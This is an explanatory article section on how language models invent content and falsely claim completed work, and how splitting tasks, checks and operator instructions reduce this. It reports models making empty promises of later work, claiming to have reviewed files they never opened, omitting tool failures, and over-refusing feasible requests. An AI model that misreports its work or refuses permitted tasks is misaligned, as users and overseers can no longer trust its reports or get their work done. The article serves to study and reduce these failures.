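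When a user shares a long book or report, the model may invent summaries of chapters it never received. The beginning of a book usually includes a table of contents, so the model may have the title of chapter 14 without its text. It can write a paragraph about witnesses and a verdict from a title such as "The Trial". If the book is famous, the model may summarise the chapter correctly from its training text, so a user who checks the summary won't notice that the chapter was missing. With an unpublished manuscript, the model makes up events that the author did not write.

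Totals can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a table lists 500 payments that add up to $1,000,000, and the model receives only the first 300, which add up to $620,000. It may report $620,000 as the total for the whole table. It may copy the $1,000,000 from an introduction, although the rows in its reply don't add up to that. Or it may write $874,000, which matches neither the source nor its own rows.

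*Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) points out that such errors are easier to find in government accounts, because their columns must add up to printed totals. But a mismatch does not always mean that the model invented something. Chat products often convert a file to plain text before the model receives it, and the conversion can change a number's apparent value. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that contains 1,000,000 but that Excel displays in thousands, as $1,000. A model that reports a budget of $1,000,000 has copied the stored number correctly, even though the user has never seen that figure on the screen.

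## How splitting a document into steps reduces invention

Suppose an archivist has a 300-page account book and wants a table of every payment in it. By Anthropic's estimate of tokens per page, the book is about 120,000 tokens long, so a leading model can take in all of it. But the table may not fit into one response, and the archivist could not easily tell whether any payments were missing. Decomposition deals with both problems by dividing the job into steps small enough to finish, and to check, within one response each:

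1. Count the units in the source, such as pages, rows or clauses. The count, *N*, should come from the file or from a person, not from the model.
2. Choose a number of units per step, *b*, whose result fits into one response with room to spare. The job then takes *N*/*b* steps, rounded up.
3. Give the model only the units for the current step, with the same instructions each time.
4. Require a page or row number on every line of output, and a line for each unit with nothing to report, such as "page 47: no payments".
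5. Compare the numbers in the output with those in the input. If any are missing, repeated or out of range, discard the output and run the step again.
6. Save the result in a file outside the chat and record that the step has passed.
7. Merge the saved results once every step has passed, using ordinary software wherever possible.

With 20 pages per step, the account book takes 15 steps. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) describes a working system that uses steps of about this size, cutting documents into chunks of 30,000 characters, or roughly 19 pages. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 2,000 characters, so a passage at the edge of one also appears in full in the next. The system records where in the source it found each value, and if two chunks give different values for the same field, it keeps both.

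When a step fits into one response, the model can write the result immediately instead of promising it for later. For this to work, each reply must contain the result of its step. ChatGPT offered the TechRadar editor a transcription in stages, but then reported that stage 1 was in progress instead of writing it.

If a step covers pages 41 to 60 and the user supplies exactly those pages, the model may misread a payment, but it does not have to guess what a missing page contained. In an ordinary chat, earlier messages stay in the input, so by the fifteenth step the input would contain the whole account book and 14 finished tables. Users can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each step.

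The page numbers let the archivist spot a false claim of completion at once. If a reply is said to cover all 20 pages but has entries for only 17, three page numbers will be missing. Without page numbers, the archivist would have to compare the table with the book to find the gap.

Such gaps can be small enough for a reader to miss. In *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote long lists of logistics records as structured data. Across 24 baseline outputs of 64 records each, it left out 10 of the 1,536 records. Across 24 outputs of 96 records each, it left out five and put six in the wrong place. Counting the records would reveal the omissions, but finding the misplaced records requires an identifier for each one.

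### The chance of a clean result

For example, if the model makes an error in 2% of steps, and errors occur independently, the chance that all 15 steps are free of errors is 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 74%. If checks catch and correct nine errors in ten, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step and that chance rises to 97%.

For *n* steps, an error rate *e* and a share *c* of errors that the checks catch and correct, the chance of a clean result is:

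P = (1 − e(1 − c))<sup>n</sup>

| Assumed error rate per step | Errors caught and corrected | Chance that all 15 steps are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 74% |
| 2% | Half | 86% |
| 2% | Nine in ten | 97% |
| 5% | None | 46% |
| 5% | Nine in ten | 93% |

Splitting does not improve these odds by itself. An error rate of 2% per 20 pages is about 0.1% per page. At that rate, a model reading all 300 pages in one pass would also have a 74% chance of making no errors. Splitting helps if the model makes fewer errors per page on short inputs, or if short steps make errors easier to catch.

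Comparing page numbers finds every skipped page but no misread amounts. If half of the errors are misread amounts, this check alone cannot do better than the 86% in the table. If the account book has a total at the foot of each page, comparing the sum of the payments with that total would catch many of the remaining errors.

Errors in real documents are often not independent. If pages 101 to 180 are poor photocopies, the errors will cluster in those four steps. At the same average error rate, clustering makes a table with no errors more likely, but a table with errors will tend to have more of them. A check is less useful if it fails for the same reason as the original step. A second model may also misread a smudged 7 as a 1, whereas a program that adds up the column may find that the total is wrong.

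### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a task language models can complete when it is split into small, checked steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

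Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, covered a single move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Software asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is the first to lead by *k* votes is:

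1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. With a three-vote lead and independent errors, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of no errors, and the system made none in the actual run.

Meyerson and colleagues also tested whether the model's errors were independent. When they ran it twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, when they counted very long or badly formatted answers as votes, more moves than expected had wrong answers in both of the first two rounds. Discarding those answers instead of repairing their format reduced the number of such moves. For the same reason, it is safer to repeat a faulty step of the account book than to patch its output.

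Under the same assumptions, requiring a two-vote lead for each step of the account book would raise the chance of a clean result from 74% to 99.4%. But this kind of voting needs answers that match exactly. Two correct tables of 150 payments may differ in an abbreviation, so voting is better suited to short answers such as a page total.

The puzzle is also easier to split than most documents. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and each move depended only on the current position. They measured whether the moves were correct, not whether the model made false claims about its work.

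### Splitting compared with a single pass

Most comparisons of split and single-pass reading measure accuracy, which does not distinguish an invented answer from an omission or a misreading. Splitting improves accuracy most on questions that require every part of a long text.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it into the model's input. GPT-5 received only basic information about the text, such as its length and a short extract. It then wrote code that cut the text into pieces, called the smaller GPT-5 mini on each piece and saved the answers in other variables. The final answer could also come from a variable, so it could be longer than the model could write in one response.

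The table compares this method with GPT-5 reading everything in one pass. In the first task, the model had to classify almost every entry in a long list and combine the results. In the second, it had to compare pairs of entries, and the score penalised both wrong and missing answers.

| Task | Length in tokens | Single pass: score and average cost | Split: score and average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
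| Combining entries | 131,000 | 44.0, $0.14 | 56.0, $0.43 |
| Comparing pairs | 32,000 | 0.1, $0.16 | 58.0, $0.33 |

Both texts fit in GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, so truncation does not explain why the single pass did worse. The separate calls also mattered. GPT-5 scored only 36.0 on the first task when it could write code but not call another model.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in older models with texts of 128,000 tokens. Splitting the text improved results on finding a number in a long list, answering questions and summarising. A weaker model working in chunks could outperform GPT-4o reading everything at once.

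Splitting made little difference in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 images of document pages. On 817 questions about documents averaging 121 pages, the model scored 0.204 with a single request and 0.193 when it read chunks and merged the answers. The interface combined and shrank the pages when a request exceeded 100 images. Splitting avoided this, but it also separated evidence that many questions needed together.

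Where a document is split can matter as much as whether it is split. *Demystifying Funding* (2026) tested data extraction from documents about UK research funding with 489 questions. The model answered 85.3% correctly when given the full document and 87.7% with the best method that split it at section boundaries and retrieved the most relevant chunks. Some other combinations of splitting and search methods were less accurate than using the full document. Because retrieval gives the model only selected passages, it suits questions about particular facts but not requests for every payment.

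Saito, Kishimoto and Tanaka (2026), in *Development of an LLM-Based System for Automatic Code Generation from HEP Publications*, measured invention as well as accuracy when they used their system to extract 27 known criteria from a particle physics paper and the papers it cited. The small model Qwen3 4B found more of the correct criteria when it received the text in chunks than when it received the full text, but it also produced many more statements that contradicted the papers. Seven of the ten chunked runs failed, compared with none of the full-text runs.

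Saito and colleagues suggest that more calls gave the model more chances to produce invalid output. Their system counted an invalid output as a failure, so repeating only the faulty step might have saved some of those runs. Only three chunked runs succeeded, so the size of the increase in invention is uncertain, but the result shows that splitting can make a weak model perform worse.

Of these comparisons, only the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, which either required or prohibited subagents, tested false completion claims directly. Requiring subagents halved the share of runs with an explicit false claim and raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Misleading reports, which contained false claims or undisclosed gaps, fell from about 276 to 183 out of 600 runs. They made up a larger share of the incomplete reviews, mainly because far fewer reviews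 were incomplete.

That experiment tested agents that divided up the work themselves. None of these comparisons tests whether a user who gives an ordinary chatbot 20 pages at a time gets fewer false completion claims. The reason to expect fewer is that the page-number check makes such claims easy to catch, not that evidence shows the model becomes more honest.

### How large each step should be

Besides the output limit, faithfulness to the source is a reason to keep steps short. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries by small, older models became less faithful towards the end, and that the decline was greater in long summaries.

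Splitting a task into the smallest possible steps does not always give the best results. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on grouping records that refer to the same person or thing. Putting several sets of records into one prompt improved the results at first, apparently because the model could use its earlier decisions as a guide, but the results worsened as the prompt grew. The researchers settled on four sets per prompt.

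An overall score can also hide errors in individual items. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) had models decide which studies to include in five research reviews. In one review, processing the studies in batches instead of one at a time raised the overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, although 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. The score gave extra weight to finding relevant studies, so it rose when the model included more of them.

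Xu and colleagues suggest testing each possible chunk size on a few documents first. In their question-answering test, the size chosen using five documents scored as well as the best size for all three models. Five documents were not always enough for summaries, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.24 with the chosen size and 0.28 with the best one.

### Distant facts and faulty merges

Xu and colleagues separate the losses from splitting into three factors:

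share of the ideal score = ρ<sub>task</sub> × ρ<sub>agg</sub> × ρ<sub>model</sub>

The first factor, ρ<sub>task</sub>, is the share of the ideal score that remains if the model reads every chunk perfectly and combines the results as well as possible. It is below 1 when the chunk results leave out connections that the answer needs. The second, ρ<sub>agg</sub>, covers losses from imperfect merging, and ρ<sub>model</sub> covers errors within the chunks. If the three were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, the system would keep 84% of the ideal score. A single pass avoids the first two losses, but the model's own errors increase with the length of the text.

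Splitting an account book loses little because each payment usually makes sense by itself. Splitting a contract can lose more, since it may define "business day" in clause 12 and use the term in clause 240. Xu and colleagues' hardest case was a long script in which the model had to identify a character whose name they had masked. The clues were spread throughout the dialogue, and splitting did badly. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens made little difference across their tasks, since an overlap keeps neighbouring sentences together but not distant ones. A user can include the contract's definitions in every step, but has to know which distant passages matter.

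*ChunkRank* (2026) shows that splitting a document badly can make answers less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions either from a whole document or from chunks, using the first answer that a chunk produced. On questions about a single fact, both methods were about equally accurate. On questions that combined several facts, the model got 55.1% right with the whole document and 34.6% with chunks. Those documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, and the researchers deliberately cut them into very small pieces, so the result does not show that a single pass is better for long documents.

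A merge can go wrong even when every step is correct. Xu and colleagues give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 1, 2 and 9, and another contains 5, 6 and 7. If each step returns its second-smallest number, the merge receives 2 and 6, and the second smallest of those is 6. To get the right answer, 2, each step must return its two smallest numbers.

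Merging summaries can introduce new errors because the model no longer has the source. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, studied a common method that summarises each chunk of a document, then merges neighbouring summaries until one remains. They had Llama 3.1 70B summarise a recent novel in several ways, then checked each claim against the book.

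| Method | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, with the end cut off if necessary | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Merging summaries | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging summaries with key sentences from the book | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging only key sentences from the book | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

In a check of one novel, splitting alone did not increase the share of correct claims, but giving the merge step sentences from the source did. With only one novel, a few claims could change how the methods rank. A larger test used an automatic score to compare summaries of 151 court cases and 194 books with summaries written by experts. Merged summaries scored about seven points higher than single-pass summaries for both court cases and books, and adding key sentences from the source raised the score by another one to four points. Splitting therefore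 seems to help a summary cover the right events, and access to the source during the merge seems to help keep it accurate.

The archivist can avoid this problem by joining the 15 tables with ordinary software, which can do this without inventing a payment. The merge needs a model only if the result requires new prose or judgement.

### Errors that pass from step to step

Some jobs carry information from one step to the next, such as updating a running summary after each chapter. An early mistake then becomes part of the input for every later step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong identifier can lead to results that agree with one another but are wrong.

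Hiding old steps from the model can help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Gemma 3 12B performed better when its input included only the most recent turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Hiding old steps suits the account book, because the model can read page 200 without the table for page 20, but it does not suit a job in which later steps depend on much earlier ones.

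For jobs that need a running summary, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proposes carrying a few known rows forward as a test. The model must reproduce these rows after each batch, and the software prompts it again if any value has changed. This can reveal that the model is losing track of earlier data, but correct test rows do not prove that the other rows are intact.

A model can invent a result even when given a single short file. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one mathematical proof with a planted error and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step without the error, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. It may have recalled the familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. A model that transcribes a standard contract could likewise replace unusual wording with the usual version and still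 give the right page numbers. A program can catch this by checking that each quoted passage appears word for word in the source.

### Who runs the steps

A user can run the procedure in any chat product by pasting in 20 pages at a time. The user knows which parts the model has received and can stop as soon as a result looks wrong. But the account book would take 15 separate requests and 15 checks, and a job with hundreds of steps would be impractical.

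An agent can work through all the parts in one turn, but this leaves the model to decide when to stop. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Most of these agents had started the work. Of the 717 final reports that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome.

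Models are also unreliable at keeping count. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had a model write down a running counter and read it back at every step. Inserted blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than they disrupted the work on individual steps. An agent could therefore process each page well and still lose track of how many it had done.

A record of opened files is only a partial check on such an agent. In the main file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file.

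Ordinary software can run the loop instead. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) points out that a loop written in code runs exactly as many times as it should, whereas a model that chooses its next action can make a mistake at every choice. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes but is not guaranteed to avoid them all. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) notes that letting the model control the process suits exploratory work, where nobody knows the steps in advance. For the account book, the archivist knows the steps as soon as they have counted the pages.

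The model and the software can also share the job. *LCM* (2026) describes a tool, "llm_map", that a model starts with a single call. The software then sends each item to a model separately, with 16 calls running at once by default. It checks the format of each reply, retries any that fail and writes the results to a file. The model that started the job cannot skip an item, because it does not run the loop. However, an invented row would still pass the check if its format were correct.

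In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model writes the loop itself, so the result depends on how well it writes code. Allowing a second level of splitting raised GPT-5's score for comparing pairs from 58.0 to 65.5. For Qwen3-Coder 480B, which made more programming errors, the same change lowered the score for combining entries from 48.0 to 26.0. A fixed program avoids this risk for the account book, but someone still has to check a sample of its entries against the pages.

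## Telling models their limits and checking their replies

Splitting a job into steps does not help a user who wants a reminder, and it requires someone to notice first that the job is too large. An operator can also tell the model in advance what it cannot do, or check each reply before the user sees it.

OpenAI appears to tell ChatGPT in advance that it cannot do background work. An unofficial copy of the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Thinking, from March 2026 and circulated online, includes a warning that the model cannot work "asynchronously or in the background" to deliver something later. The copy may be incomplete or out of date.

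The same instructions tell the model not to ask the user to wait and not to estimate how long future work will take. If a task is too heavy, the model should hand over what it has so far and be honest about what it hasn't done, instead of asking a clarifying question. These rules cover the failures with the spreadsheet and the illustrated *Moby-Dick*, where ChatGPT gave time estimates and repeatedly asked questions.

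The copy also bars the model from promising background work unless it calls the "automations" tool, ChatGPT's scheduler. This conflicts slightly with the main warning, because a model that took the warning literally would refuse requests for reminders that it could set.

The effect of the warning is unknown, because no published study appears to compare ChatGPT with and without it. In March 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI still found some claims of background work with GPT-5.4. If that model had a similar warning, the warning did not eliminate the claims.

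### Developers' written rules

OpenAI also publishes general rules for how its models should behave, in a document called the Model Spec. The April 2025 version required the assistant to say explicitly when it could not fulfil an instruction (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be open about what they know and do not know. The French technology site Clubic gives an example closer to false claims about work in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes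 exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family, and has to admit to the user that it failed, then ask whether they are willing to pay.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version), Claude should meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include honesty about what it did and did not do. Delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise counts as a form of dishonesty. An agent that leaves files unread and doesn't say so would probably fall short of these standards, even if every sentence in its report is true.

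These documents describe the companies' goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models do not fully comply. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time and the older GPT-4o 72%. Despite the goals in its constitution, Claude Fable 5 often claimed to have fully reviewed a set of files when it had not opened all of them.

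### Three fixes for empty promises

Tang and colleagues tested three things an operator can do without retraining the model, using the same 293 requests and four small models as in their main experiment:

- **State the facts.** The system prompt gains a short paragraph describing the runtime. Without tools, it begins "You run only when the user sends a message." It contains no advice.
- **Give directions.** A "capability card" in the system prompt tells the model what to do. With a scheduler, the model must call it immediately if the user wants something later, must never promise an action it has not scheduled, and must say plainly when no tool can help.
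- **Check and rewrite.** Software runs the checker for empty commitments, unanchored promises and false claims on every finished reply. If it flags one, the same model rewrites the reply to remove the promise or claim and explain how the user can get the result.

Before any fix, the general assistant failed in 45.9% of replies without tools and 14.8% with a scheduler. With the scheduler, it also refused 6.9% of the requests it could have carried out. The table shows the change from these rates in percentage points.

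| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give directions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

When the model had no tools, telling it the facts nearly halved the failure rate and raised the share of honest deferrals from 41.2% to 63.8%. The other two fixes left failure rates of about 5% and 3%. None of the three fixes can cause over-refusal here, because the model cannot carry out any of the requests.

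Failures on requests to remember something were the hardest to fix. A model told that it does not remember past conversations can still reply "I'll remember that." Across both roles, the models without tools originally failed on 82% of these requests. The failure rate was still 56% with the facts, 28% with the directions and 14% after rewriting.

Memory also explains much of the failure rate with a scheduler, which cannot store a preference for the next conversation. In that setup, the models failed on 62% of memory requests, compared with 3% to 6% of requests for reminders, monitoring or later delivery. Given the mix of requests, memory accounts for about two thirds of the failures. Stating the facts reduced memory failures to 50%, but failures rose slightly on the three kinds of request the scheduler could serve.

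The over-refusal rate should be calculated only from requests the model could have fulfilled. The scheduler could serve 193 of the 293 requests. In 1,000 requests with the same mix, the directions would prevent about 44 failures and cause about 58 extra refusals, while rewriting would prevent 125 failures and cause about five extra refusals. The directions may still be worth having, because a user who is told "I can't set reminders" can set a phone alarm instead of trusting an empty promise and possibly missing a rent payment.

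The effect also varied widely between models. When Gemma had a scheduler, stating the facts lowered its failure rate from 17.4% to 12.6% but nearly doubled its over-refusals, from 9.3% to 18.1%. Stating them doubled Llama's failure rate, from 6.8% to 13.7%, when it had a ticketing tool. An operator would therefore have to test even this one harmless-looking paragraph of facts on its own model and tools.

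Rewriting takes more computation because the checker has to process every reply, and it sent 29.2% of the original replies back for rewriting. The user presumably has to wait, since a reply already on the screen cannot be quietly corrected. The checker also wrongly flags some replies, but many of these are honest deferrals, which a rewrite should not harm much.

The measured benefit of rewriting may be somewhat overstated. The same checker flagged the drafts and graded the rewritten replies, so a rewrite could pass by avoiding wording the checker recognises. The human annotators labelled replies from the main experiment, not the rewritten ones.

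Stating the facts also helped GPT-6.1 Sol, whose failure rate without tools fell from 4.4% to 1.7% by its own grading. But its failure rate was already low, and the paragraph is most useful to operators who run small models.

### Why the scheduler stays unused

None of the three fixes reliably gets the model to call the scheduler. Stating the facts tells the model that a scheduled task can start it again, but doesn't tell it to create one. The share of promises made without the necessary scheduler call did not fall, and may have risen.

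The directions do include making the call. However, a model can follow "never promise a later action you have not scheduled" either by scheduling the action or by not promising it, and the small models often did the latter. Over-refusals rose by 8.8 points, while the share of promises without a call hardly changed (+0.7 points).

Tang and colleagues' software rewrites the reply after the model has finished its tool calls, and it doesn't change those calls. Suppose the model drafts "I'll remind you at nine" without having called the scheduler. The rewritten reply will say that no reminder exists and suggest a phone alarm, but the user will still have no reminder, even though the product could have set one.

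A developer could instead send the flagged draft back to the model and let it make the missing tool call. Tang and colleagues did not test this. False alarms would do more harm than they do when the model only rewords its reply, because a needless tool call could create a reminder the user never wanted or open a ticket that staff have to read.

### Making the model report what it has

The fixes for empty promises concern what happens after the reply, but a model also has to report honestly on work that failed during its turn. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed. There were 20 tasks for each of five problems: a page that would not load, a missing attachment, code that did not run, a refused permission and out-of-date data.

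Six models answered each task twice under three sets of instructions. The ordinary prompt asked for an accurate and helpful response. A second prompt also told the model not to claim any access, check or result that it lacked evidence for, and to disclose the problem. The third required a report in four parts: status, evidence, limitation and next action. If a contract was missing, for example, the report would give the status as blocked, include the file tool's error message as evidence, list the unread contract as the limitation and suggest uploading it again as the next action.

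| Share of replies | Ordinary prompt | Told to be transparent | Four-part report |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The general instruction worked much better for some models than for others. It cut false claims of success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3. With the four-part report, no model's rate exceeded 2%. This agrees with *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, in which a required status line reduced dishonest answers more than instructions to verify the result did. When a report has a blank field for the limitation, admitting it may be the natural thing for the model to write next.

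Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, made false claims of success in 6.0% of its replies to the ordinary prompt, the lowest rate of any model, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest. Zhu and colleagues' tasks show the model an explicit failure, whereas a model that makes an empty promise has to work out for itself that nothing will run later. A model could therefore be good at reporting a failure it has been shown but poor at recognizing that it can't work later, or the reverse.

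The rates for the ordinary prompt depend heavily on how the user asked. Some of the invented users demanded a choice between fixed answers, and others told the model to conceal the failure. The three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first falsely claimed success in 85.0% of replies to the forced choices. With neutral wording, the rate was already close to zero. The four-part report therefore helps most when a user's request doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. However, the tasks also differed between the kinds of pressure, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

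A more serious weakness is that every task was impossible, so a model that always reported failure would have scored very well. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the four-part report makes models deny success when a tool has worked, an error that Tang and colleagues' directions did cause. The people grading the replies could also recognise the four-part format, and there was no second set of grades to check theirs against.

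Newer models still leave out failures. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

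OpenAI could therefore correct much of the behaviour with instructions alone, but instructions in Codex presumably do not help someone who uses the same models in another company's product. A checker for false statements would also miss the problem, because a report that never mentions the missing file may contain no false sentence. A required field for limitations gives the model a specific place to state the missing information. Training can change a model's behaviour in every product that uses it. OpenAI tried this by rewarding gpt-5-thinking for admitting that tasks were impossible, but the later models' omissions suggest that such training does not fully solve the problem.

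### Giving the model real background tools

An operator can also make the promise true by adding the missing feature. With a scheduler, the product can send the reminder when a model says "I'll remind you at nine." A long document requires a job system or an agent that keeps working while the user is away. A scheduler alone isn't enough, because a reminder to deliver a translation tomorrow only starts another turn with the same output limit.

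Giving a model a tool helps only with the promises that the tool lets it keep. In Tang and colleagues' tests, when the general assistant had no tools, 54.8% of its promises were empty because the model would not be running at the right time. With a scheduler, that share fell to 0.2%, but 32.1% of its promises were still empty because they required something else the model could not do, such as sending an email. With memory instead of a scheduler, the model could keep its promises to remember, but 59.5% of its promises were still empty because of timing.

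As the empty promises disappear, other errors replace them, including the unanchored promise. The user cannot tell it from a real promise by its wording, and may trust it more because earlier reminders arrived.

Models can also make the opposite error of refusing requests they could carry out, and a cautious role can make this more common. When given a scheduler, the utility company's support agent refused 12.8% of the requests it could have carried out, compared with 6.9% for the general assistant. Without tools, the support agent had been more honest than the general assistant because it refused more often. An operator that adds a scheduler should therefore revise old instructions that tell the model it can never act later.

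GPT-6.1 Sol largely avoided both errors. It failed to make the necessary call for only 1.2% of its promises and never refused a task it could have done. However, it scheduled something in just 34.8% of its replies, compared with 54.8% for the small models, because it often asked the user a question first. Asking is sensible if the user has not given a time for the reminder, but no reminder will arrive if the user closes the chat without answering.

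### Checks a user can make

A user cannot add a checker to ChatGPT or read its record of tool calls. But under Tang and colleagues' rule, a promise of later work needs a tool call in the same turn, and a real call usually leaves something the user can look for, such as a file, an entry in a list of scheduled tasks or a job with a status.

| The chatbot writes | What to ask for or look at | Reason for doubt |
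|---|---|---|
| "I'm working on it" | The part that is finished, in the next reply | Another question or time estimate |
| "Your file is ready" | The file itself, opened and compared with the source | A dead link, placeholder text or missing pages |
| "The job is queued" | The job identifier, and its status outside the chat | The identifier appears only in the chat |
| "I've set a reminder" | The product's list of scheduled tasks | No entry with the right date and time |
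| "I've escalated your case" | An email or account page from the company | Staff cannot find the case number |

An identifier is weak evidence by itself, as Fisk Bennett found with his case number. It is useful only if it leads to a record that the chatbot did not write.

Asking for partial output is usually the best check. It requires no knowledge of the product, and the request starts a new turn in which the model can do some of the work. The output still needs checking against the source, because a model asked for results may invent them. "How much longer will it take?" is a poor question because it assumes that a job exists, and the model can easily answer with a plausible number.

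A user can also prevent some of these claims in the original request by writing, for example, "Do as much as you can in this reply. Then list what you finished, what you left out and what you need from me." This borrows from Zhu and colleagues' four-part report, though they tested instructions an operator set in advance, not users' requests. If the chatbot still answers with a promise, starting a new conversation with a smaller piece of the job is probably better than continuing, because the old promise would remain in the model's input.

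The TechRadar editor could have asked ChatGPT to transcribe the first of his nine photographs in its next reply. The photographs averaged fewer than 30 rows each, so within a few minutes he would have had either rows to compare with the picture or a good reason to stop waiting.
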